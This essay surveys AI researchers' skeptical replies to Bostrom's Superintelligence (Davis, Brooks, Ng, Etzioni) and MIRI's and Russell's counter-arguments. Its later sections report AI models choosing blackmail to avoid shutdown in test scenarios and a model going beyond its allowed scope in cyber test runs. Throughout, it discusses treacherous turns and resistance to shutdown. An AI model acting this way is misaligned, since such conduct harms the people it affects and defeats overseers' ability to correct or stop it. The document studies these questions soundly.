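# AI researchers' skeptical responses to Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014–2017

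## What Superintelligence argued and why AI researchers responded

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Its author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He argued that machines far more intelligent than people could end human control of the future, and that work on preventing this should start long before anyone can build them. The book reached a much larger audience than academic philosophy usually does. Between 2014 and 2017, several prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers responded in reviews, blog posts and magazine articles that the danger was too remote to work on or that fear of it rested on a misunderstanding of the technology.

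*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes an older definition of his, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Human-level machine intelligence, a lower bar, means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Researchers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, as opposed to narrow AI built for one.

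### The argument in five steps

Bostrom develops his argument over nine chapters, with many digressions. Others have since laid it out more formally, including the philosopher Gregor Betz in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) and Vold and Harris in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). The main argument is as follows.

1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible. Evolution produced general intelligence at least once, without aiming at it, so engineers may be able to do the same. Bostrom puts limited weight on this. He estimates that replaying the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, and he concludes that evolution tells us little about how hard the job is or how long it will take. He also points to several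 separate routes, such as programming an AI or copying a human brain in software, any one of which might succeed. Past predictions of AI came too early, he grants, but that does not make it impossible.

2. Superintelligence may follow quickly, through an intelligence explosion: a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. Bostrom takes the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Bostrom treats the speed of the process as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. If the rise is fast, the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination.

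3. High intelligence does not bring good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allows exceptions: a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not depend on scepticism about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, a system could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

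4. Most goals give reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A system that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to prevent people from changing its goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more matter and energy help with nearly any project. Bostrom adds a qualification that summaries tend to lose, which is that an agent surrounded by rivals of similar power, or without the technology to use new resources cheaply, may find expansion not worth the cost.

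5. People must therefore solve the control problem beforehand. The control problem is the problem of making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers would want. The obvious approach is to test the system in a closed environment and release it once it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a system with harmful goals, if it were clever enough to understand its situation, would also behave well under test, since good behaviour is what gets it released. He calls the later change of conduct the "treacherous turn". Some method of control has to be in place, and has to work, in the very first system that becomes superintelligent.

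Bostrom infers from these claims that a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, by which he means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

Even some people who took the book seriously questioned the intelligence explosion. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, cites the economist Robin Hanson, who held that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit both human and artificial intelligence. Neither objection is decisive, and the argument may not need the explosion at all. Vold and Harris note that more recent versions leave it out, since human developers have strong incentives to make the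 improvements themselves, and a system well short of superintelligence could do enormous damage if it controlled something critical enough, such as military decisions.

Vold and Harris also show how modest the conclusion is. Their premises are mostly about what it is possible to build, and imply only that people could build an AI that threatens humanity. They call the probability of this risk very low, although they say elsewhere that they do not aim to assign probabilities. Showing that the threat is likely by default requires further assumptions about which goals designers will manage to install and how much power the system will have.

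### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. While it is weak, it pleases its owners by ordering wire, scheduling the machines and making more paperclips. If it then became superintelligent, the orthogonality thesis implies that its greater intelligence would give it no reason to abandon this goal and would simply make it better at achieving it. Instrumental convergence implies that it would also have reason to secure more metal and energy, and to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would halt production. Humans could interfere with production, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. In Bostrom's scenario, the system converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

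Bostrom argues that limiting the system's goal is harder than it looks. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. After the millionth clip, the system assigns a probability *p*, close to 1, to having succeeded. Stopping has an expected value of *p*. Making a few more, in case some of the first million were defective, has an expected value of *p* + ε, where ε is tiny but positive. A system that always picks the action with the highest expected value therefore continues. Asking for exactly one million does not help, since the system can recount the clips and then build more computers to check its count. Telling it to accept any plan with a 95% chance of success also fails, because the first such plan it finds might involve taking over the galaxy.

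These results hold for an agent that maximizes expected value and has nothing in its goal that penalizes side effects, as Bostrom says himself. He claims that people convince themselves too easily that they have found a safe goal, not that none exists.

The system in this story does not have to hate anyone, because harm to people is a by-product of a goal that has nothing to do with them. Stephen Hawking later made the same point, in a passage that Vold and Harris quote, with the example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any ill will. The system does not need to be conscious either, only able to model the world, compare plans and carry them out. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might understand perfectly well that its makers never meant this. But its goal would still be paperclips, and it would treat what they meant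 only as useful information about them.

### What Bostrom did not claim

Many of the replies concerned when superintelligence might arrive. Bostrom wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI was near, or that anyone could predict the date with precision. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century. He reported surveys of expert opinion, but thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates. He also chose not to base his case on Moore's law or curves of economic growth.

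Bostrom wanted work to start early because he thought the problem was difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the same questions, made this argument most directly in November 2014. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* compared AI safety with climate change. The greatest risks of both lay decades off, but thousands of researchers and officials were already working on the climate and only a handful on AI. MIRI expected the safety work to take several decades of preparation. If that is right, a forecast that human-level AI is forty years away is not a reason to wait, though a forecast of several centuries would be a much stronger one.

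Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying whether such a system would be conscious. He thought the answer mattered for some moral questions but not for what the system would do. He did not present catastrophe as inevitable, since he thought people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values. He also warned that many of the points in the book were probably wrong.

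### How the argument reached the public in 2014

Newspapers reported few of these qualifications. The alarm began shortly before the book came out. On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an opinion piece by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by a new Hollywood film, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". At the end they named four research institutes, including Bostrom's, and asked what people could do now to improve the odds. TechRadar headlined its report *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, with the line "Now that's scary" underneath.

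Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did the most to publicize the book. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Bill Gates also recommended the book. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, described it as a dense meditation that had nonetheless become a *Times* best-seller.

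Brundage complained that the media had mischaracterized both Bostrom and his endorsers. He singled out opinion pieces that tried to debunk the worry by listing what current AI could not do, which misses the point about starting early. He cited a January 2015 *Business Insider* article that gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to expect intelligent robots to kill everyone. Academics made similar mistakes. On the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, and attributed the fear to projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. MIRI answered that Pinker had endorsed the orthogonality thesis. In the scenario at issue, a machine with no craving for dominance takes control because control is useful for almost any goal.

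AI researchers had professional reasons to speak up. Apart from Russell, the people in the headlines did not build AI systems, and the researchers who did were reading confident accounts of their own field by physicists and businessmen. Researchers had also overpromised before, and funding had collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, in periods known as "AI winters". Bostrom recalls in his first chapter that after the second collapse even academics avoided the term "AI". In *The Myth Of AI*, which opened the Edge discussion, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) described a cycle of premature promises followed by lost funding and ruined careers, and said that this criticism was widely shared. To anyone who remembered those years, talk of machines about to take over the world must have sounded like another inflated promise. The warnings also attracted money, though for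 a different kind of research. Musk gave $10 million for work on AI safety, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre under Bostrom.

### The researchers and their replies

Six people account for most of the exchange, four of them skeptics. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on common-sense reasoning. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Andrew Ng, a machine learning specialist, was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. On the other side, Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, a professor at Berkeley, is co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook.

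- October 2014: Davis reviews the book in "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence".
- November 2014: Brooks posts *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on his company's website, and the site Robohub reprints it. Russell replies to Brooks and others on Edge.
- December 2014: Etzioni publishes the essay "AI Won't Exterminate Us, It Will Empower Us".
- January 2015: Brooks returns to the subject on Edge, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*.
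- March 2015: Ng compares worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.
- September 2016: Etzioni reports a survey of AI researchers in *MIT Technology Review*.
- November 2016: Dafoe and Russell answer Etzioni in the same magazine.
- September 2017: Brooks publishes "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI".

These pieces have different targets. Davis's review and Etzioni's 2016 article address Bostrom by name, but Brooks's 2014 post mentions neither Bostrom nor the book. Brooks was answering a run of press articles and, in his words, "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", and Motherboard reported the post as a rebuke to Musk and Hawking. Ng was also responding to the general alarm, although Vold and Harris count him among the critics who think the argument mistakes machines for people. An objection to evil robots can be a sound reply to the headlines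 without addressing Bostrom's five steps, because none of them involves an evil robot. Brooks also argued that volitional AI was most likely centuries away, which does bear on the book, since Bostrom's case for starting early is weaker if there is that much time.

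## Ernest Davis's review of the book

Ernest Davis kept closer to Bostrom's text than Brooks or Ng did. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) summarizes the book, praises part of it and makes four objections, each to an assumption Davis thinks Bostrom relies on. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the review the following year under the same title (Davis, 2015).

The first three chapters cover possible routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, genetic changes to people, brain-computer interfaces and large networks. Davis called them the best survey of this material he had seen. His complaints concern the rest of the book, which covers dangers and strategies. He noted that Bostrom does not commit to a date or a probability, but he thought the tone implied a probability of at least one half.

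MIRI replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI considered the review one of the more substantive critiques of its assumptions, but complained that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. That complaint is fair for some of Davis's four objections and less so for others.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion is built around one equation:

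rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, by programmers or by the system itself, and recalcitrance is the difficulty. In symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Suppose the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence: *O* = *cI*, with *c* a constant. If recalcitrance, *R*, is also constant, then d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*)*I*, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If each gain makes the next one harder in proportion, so that *R* = *kI*, then d*I*/d*t* = *c*/*k*. Growth is then linear, and going from 100 units of intelligence to 101 takes as long as going from 1 to 2. If improvement instead gets easier as the system improves, with *R* = *k*/*I*, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. One of Bostrom's illustrative curves does so after 18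 months, though he adds that physical limits on information processing would prevent this.

So the same equation is compatible with both an intelligence explosion and steady, unremarkable progress. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, which the equation does not specify.

Davis also had a more basic objection to representing intelligence as a single number, *I*. He argued that processing speed, brain size and memory can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they do not seem to explain the differences between people. He expected Bostrom to reply that the single number was a simplification to make the analysis concrete. But the conclusion, in his view, depends on that simplification, and without it there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence.

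MIRI answered that Bostrom had labelled the equations as "intended for illustration only" and had noted that a system's abilities could be represented in many dimensions. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom says we would learn very little from hearing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, since the system might just be extremely good at IQ tests. MIRI preferred a version of Good's argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". It applies Good's reasoning to programming ability alone, and adds that if programming ability tends to correlate with other reasoning abilities, these should rise sharply too, unless something prevents it.

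*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, treats intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. It still expects a fast rise unless there is a bottleneck, which there might well be. For example, suppose progress in programming depends on whichever is scarcer, programming skill or experimental data, and recalcitrance is constant. Skill grows exponentially while it is the scarcer of the two. If the supply of data stays fixed, growth becomes linear once skill overtakes it. An intelligence explosion is still possible if intelligence has several dimensions, but there are more places where it could stall.

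MIRI defended the use of crude quantities with a story about a Sumerian merchant who notices, soon after the invention of writing, that good ideas help people find better ones. He predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster, and he is right even though the quantity is very vague. But he could not have known whether the acceleration would take fifty years or five thousand, and Davis's doubts were about speed. Davis's objection does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it weakens any confidence that one would take days or months. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* sides with Bostrom on most points but concedes that the chapter would have been stronger with models of more than one dimension.

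### Speed and power

Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over the rest of nature. Davis replies that a much larger increase, earlier in the evolution that led to humans, had no such effect. Bostrom also compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, given that elephants have far bigger brains and mice still get on perfectly well.

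MIRI thought the comparison with animals was weak evidence either way. A computer could have advantages that no mammal has over another, because people can copy its software, edit it, give it more memory and run it on faster hardware. Evolution would have had great trouble producing any of these advantages, so their absence from nature is poor evidence that they would not matter.

Davis and MIRI disagreed most sharply about speed. Davis wrote that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, provided someone is willing to wait ten times as long: "all that running faster does is to save you time". MIRI answered that people would not have enough time. Bostrom had noted that a speedup of at least a millionfold over the human brain is physically possible, since light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch more than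 a million times faster than neurons fire. With a millionfold speedup, a machine would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day, and 250,000 years in three months.

Davis is right about what the slower machine could eventually do, but in a contest the slower side does not get extra time. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* describes a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and predicts that the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. Speed therefore brings dominance only if others do not have it too. Hanson and Bostrom had the same disagreement about a single leading project.

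MIRI noted a second limit in a footnote. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, someone has to build it first, and the speed of thought may then matter less than the supply of materials. For example, a ten-year project might involve nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for equipment and results. A millionfold speedup in thinking would cut the nine years to about five minutes, but the project would still take a year, so the overall gain would be tenfold. That is a large advantage, but it also gives people a year to notice what is happening, and MIRI accepted that slow physical work would make an AI easier to monitor. The protection is weaker in fields such as programming, which involve much less waiting for equipment. MIRI thought that unexpected obstacles might turn up, but that nobody should count on them.

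### Did Bostrom claim omnipotence?

Davis accused Bostrom of believing that large intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", enough to outwit eight billion people working together. He found the clearest evidence in Bostrom's account of the benefits if all goes well, in which a superintelligence has "virtually eliminated" the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and a single world authority under its control has ended wars and technology races. Davis also mocked Bostrom's suggestion that philosophers might leave their problems for superintelligent AI to solve, a prediction he considered only slightly more likely than the apocalypse.

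"Omnipotence" is Davis's word, and MIRI pointed out that Bostrom never says intelligence can produce it. MIRI offered chimpanzees as a better comparison, since humans have a decisive advantage over them while remaining limited in many ways. Bostrom also qualifies his sentence about natural disasters, saying that the countermeasures would work against most such hazards or at least make them survivable. Still, Davis's objection has a basis in the book. A superintelligence has very great power over people in Bostrom's scenarios, and showing that it would not be omnipotent does not show that it would be powerful enough to win.

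No government or company has ever taken over the world, despite the intelligence of the people it employed, which is one reason to doubt that a superintelligent AI could. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* quotes Bostrom's answer that organizations lose efficiency as they grow because their members have their own aims and leak secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have different aims. This is a reason to think an AI could grow past the size at which a company becomes unmanageable, but it doesn't show how much larger it could get.

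### Is ethics one of AI's easier problems?

Davis's longest objection was that Bostrom treats intelligence as more or less easy to build and ethics as extremely hard to add. Bostrom stressed that a programmer must reduce moral terms to operations on computer memory. Davis found this strangely similar to the 1960s arguments against machine intelligence, which Bostrom rejects. Davis also pointed out that Bostrom compared the task with computer vision, apparently without noticing that he was already assuming someone would solve computer vision.

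Davis thought that understanding ethics as people do was "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine needs some grasp of morality to follow a story, and certainly needs one to manipulate people as skillfully as Bostrom's superintelligence does, because people distrust anyone who seems amoral. Once a machine has that understanding, Davis wrote, it is "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting it to behave accordingly.

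Davis proposed a rule for constraining a superintelligent AI. Its designers would choose a set of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the AI has read, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. Davis offered the rule as a minimum standard, enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving anyone, not as a guide to everyday decisions. He distrusted Bostrom's interest in having a superintelligence work out a better morality than ours, and said he would feel safer with one that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

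MIRI liked part of Davis's proposal. Bostrom himself had argued that the values an AI learns should come from "an object at a particular time", and Davis's choice of dead people serves the same purpose. But if programmers added the rule before the AI was intelligent, they would have to define "admirable" and "disapprove" in code, and would probably get them wrong. If they added it later, the AI could understand the words, but it would already have goals, and people would have to rely on those goals to make it follow the rule. MIRI's main answer was that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, which is the orthogonality thesis applied to Davis's proposal. Davis had shown why a capable AI would probably understand morality, but had said almost nothing about why it would act on that understanding.

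### What language models have shown since

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text, have made it possible to test both halves of the dispute. Davis's view held up well on the first half. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett observed that GPT-4, released that year by OpenAI, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words were ambiguous. GPT-4 gained this understanding by learning from text, much as Davis expected an AI to gain it by understanding stories, without any programmer reducing morality to memory addresses.

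People have had a long and bad-tempered argument about whether this refutes Bostrom. Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them, by which he means having something people can consult to learn whether an outcome is good or bad. He separates both from getting an AI to care about those values. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to expect difficulty in both specifying values and making an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 showed specifying them to be easier than they had thought. He did not accuse them of believing that an advanced AI would fail to understand people, though many readers thought he had, and a year later he blamed his own careless wording for the misreading.

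According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. A MIRI research agenda that he quotes supports them, citing Bostrom's eighth chapter for the view that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must also be built to pursue it. Similarly, people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Yet one of the researchers, Rob Bensinger, admitted that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early. This bears on MIRI's reply to Davis because developers now have systems that understand moral language well before they have a superintelligence, so they can state values in ordinary words and train on them.

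Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the values and conduct it wants from them in *Claude's Constitution*, a plain-language document written for the model to read. The document loosely resembles Davis's rule, since it would be useless to a system without a good grasp of what people mean. Anthropic warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match the description.

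How often a model understands that something is wrong but does it anyway depends heavily on its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional situations in which a model could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the harmful option in 22% of cases, and some of its written reasoning shows this gap between understanding and conduct. In one example, the model noted that what it was considering might count as blackmail, called this an ethical gray area, and went ahead because a shutdown would end its work towards its goal. Calling it a "gray area" suggests that the model's moral judgement was also at fault, so this is not purely a case of knowing better and not caring.

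The researchers first trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. They had the most success with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. But when the researchers left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

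This is good evidence that training can instil values that carry over to unfamiliar situations, which MIRI's reply gave little reason to expect. It is also fairly direct evidence against Davis's remark about technical difficulty, since the models understood ethics from the start and the researchers still had to experiment to learn how to make them act on it. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour their tests miss, and do not know whether the methods will keep working on more capable systems.

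Later reports from the same company are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to poor security, and partly to motivated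 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a mild, real form of what Bostrom's paperclip example describes.

None of this involves a superintelligence, and people who work on the problem draw different lessons from it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

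MIRI also thought ethics differed from vision because people could not safely leave it to the AI. Progress in ethics is much harder to check than progress on visual puzzles, and an AI that gets ethics wrong may be just as powerful as one that gets it right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a part of the problem where checking is possible. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on larger models. So AI can already do some of the work that MIRI thought people would have to do themselves. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks exist for them, and MIRI was worried about cases without such benchmarks.

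### The off switch and limits on research

Davis thought general AI posed some risk. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and he wanted every machine to have an off switch. If a robot might try to preserve itself, he proposed that its builders put a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal. He suggested a small grenade as a more dramatic option. He dismissed one of Bostrom's alternatives, which was to let the AI suspect that it lives in a simulation whose operators punish bad behaviour. Davis saw this as the old belief in a God who punishes sin.

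An off switch is easy to build, as Davis said, but somebody must know when to use it, and an AI planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would hide the need until too late. A switch inside one robot also does little about software that can run on many computers. MIRI therefore regarded shutdown buttons as a useful addition that would still need a system that accepts correction. When the research group AI Impacts interviewed Davis in 2019 for *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he still disagreed with Bostrom about off switches, the link between intelligence and power, and the difficulty of encoding safe ethical principles.

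Near the end of the review, Davis grants that something can always go wrong, and that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence with no moral sense and control of its own off switch. He says one might reasonably conclude that nobody should build a computer with anything close to human intelligence. He would not object to restrictions that stopped AI research "far short of human intelligence", like the guidelines that biologists drew up at Asilomar for research on recombinant DNA. On this point he was ready to go further than Bostrom, who assumed that superintelligence was coming and asked how to make it safe. Davis found such limits easy to accept because he did not expect them to affect any research in the foreseeable future.

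## Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng on why worry was premature

Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng argued mostly from their experience of building AI systems, whereas Davis argued with Bostrom chapter by chapter. Both thought the technology of the day was too far from anything dangerous to be worth worrying about yet. Brooks made the case at length in three pieces between 2014 and 2017, while Ng is remembered for one remark about Mars.

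### Intent and malevolence

In a November 2014 post on Robohub, Brooks told readers to relax. He thought people had mistaken real progress in deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large numbers of examples, for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. Deep learning could pick out cats in videos, but it did little to help a machine know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It also didn't give a machine intent or "any overarching goals". He argued that a malevolent AI would need intent, a deep understanding of people, and hands or tools good enough to beat them.

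Brooks used his own robots as evidence. The Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot in the world at the time, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles a patch of floor for as long as it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist. Brooks said nobody was really trying to combine such a robot with a system like IBM's Watson, which answered questions from a large store of knowledge, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood.

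Russell replied to Brooks and others on Edge that month. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from January 2015, quotes the core of his answer, that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Russell called a decision high-quality if it scored well on the objective the designer supplied. Without assuming malice, he argued that this objective may leave out things people value, and he also relied on instrumental convergence.

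Russell added that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a factory has 100 kilowatts to divide between production, *p*, and cleaning its waste water, *c*, so that *p* + *c* = 100. The owners want both, and their satisfaction, measured by *p* × *c*, peaks at 2,500 when each gets 50. But they tell the control system only to maximize *p*. Because cleaning uses power without increasing *p*, the best solution is then *p* = 100 and *c* = 0, which reduces the owners' satisfaction to zero.

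A weaker optimizer would do less damage. If it raised production only to 60, the owners would still be at 2,400, while at 90 they would be at 900. So making a system better at its task can leave its owners worse off. This happens only when there is a trade-off, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often". If cleaning used no power, cutting it would not raise production. The owners could add clean water to the objective, but they would then have to think of everything else that competes with production.

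Russell's reply addresses malevolence, but it does not show that deep learning could produce a system with goals and enough understanding to pursue them. Brooks was right that the systems of 2014 had little of either. Language models have since shown more of both. In the blackmail tests described earlier, a deep learning system pursued an assigned goal and used what it knew about a person to avoid being shut down. Philosophers can dispute whether this was real intent, but as MIRI pointed out, Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether it was.

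### Centuries away, or unknown?

Brooks gave two kinds of evidence for his timescale, the first being slow progress on particular problems. People had been flying winged aircraft for more than a century before Russ Tedrake's group at MIT got one to land on a branch, and the advance came mainly from working out the equations, not from faster computers. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down millions of logical sentences about everyday life, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them.

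The second was a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI from 1950 onwards. Experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He then wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within the next thirty years.

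In a comment that MIRI quotes, Sotala found it "slightly curious" that Brooks could say nobody knows and then be so confident in the next paragraph. Sotala read his own study as a reason to avoid confidence in either direction.

Sotala was right about the study. If experts have been no good at predicting human-level AI, that is reason to doubt Brooks's prediction too, and past forecasts that were too early don't show how late the correct one would be. Brooks's remaining examples, the aircraft and Cyc, show only that some problems could not be solved with the methods people had tried. MIRI compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight. Someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts had good reason to doubt that aircraft would arrive within sixty years, but no good reason to say they were centuries off. MIRI accepted that people in 2015 might instead be in the position of someone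 in 1750.

Russell used a more dramatic example against Brooks in 2014 and again in an essay for Edge the next year. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell chose this example with hindsight, and experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that never worked. Still, it shows that an expert's confidence can be a very poor guide when progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

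Cyc turned out to be a poor guide to how machines would acquire everyday knowledge. Language models learned, by predicting text, much of what Lenat's team had been writing out by hand. Brooks was right that more computing power would not be enough by itself, since the models also needed the transformer, a new network design published in 2017.

MIRI added that even a late date for human-level AI would be little comfort if developing safe AI took longer. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) later asked Brooks and 22 others, most of them AI researchers, for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. The only two who would answer on the record were the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200.

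### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, argued that people wrongly judge machines the way they judge one another, by inferring broader ability from a small sample. The inference works well for people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions in your language, you can reasonably ask them how to pay on the bus. Chess programs played better than any human, but they could not explain a good move in a way that would help anyone learn, and had no understanding that they were playing a game. An image-labelling program could correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and it could not tell a robot where to hold the baby's bottle.

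Brooks (2017) made this point again in "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". A person who recognizes a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether a person can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. He wrote that the image-labelling systems of 2017 had "no chance" of answering such questions.

These examples are now out of date, because current models can look at the photo and answer all of those questions. The distinction has lasted better. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to help him move a compiler to Apple's M1 chips. It gave detailed instructions that used nonexistent library calls, with names that fitted Apple's conventions perfectly. A human programmer who could write the rest of that answer would probably have known that the calls did not exist. Brooks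 concludes that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate.

This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one impressive result, but Bostrom had not done that. Uneven ability also doesn't make a system safe, because a model that sometimes calls library functions that don't exist may still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Would a dangerous machine understand the harm?

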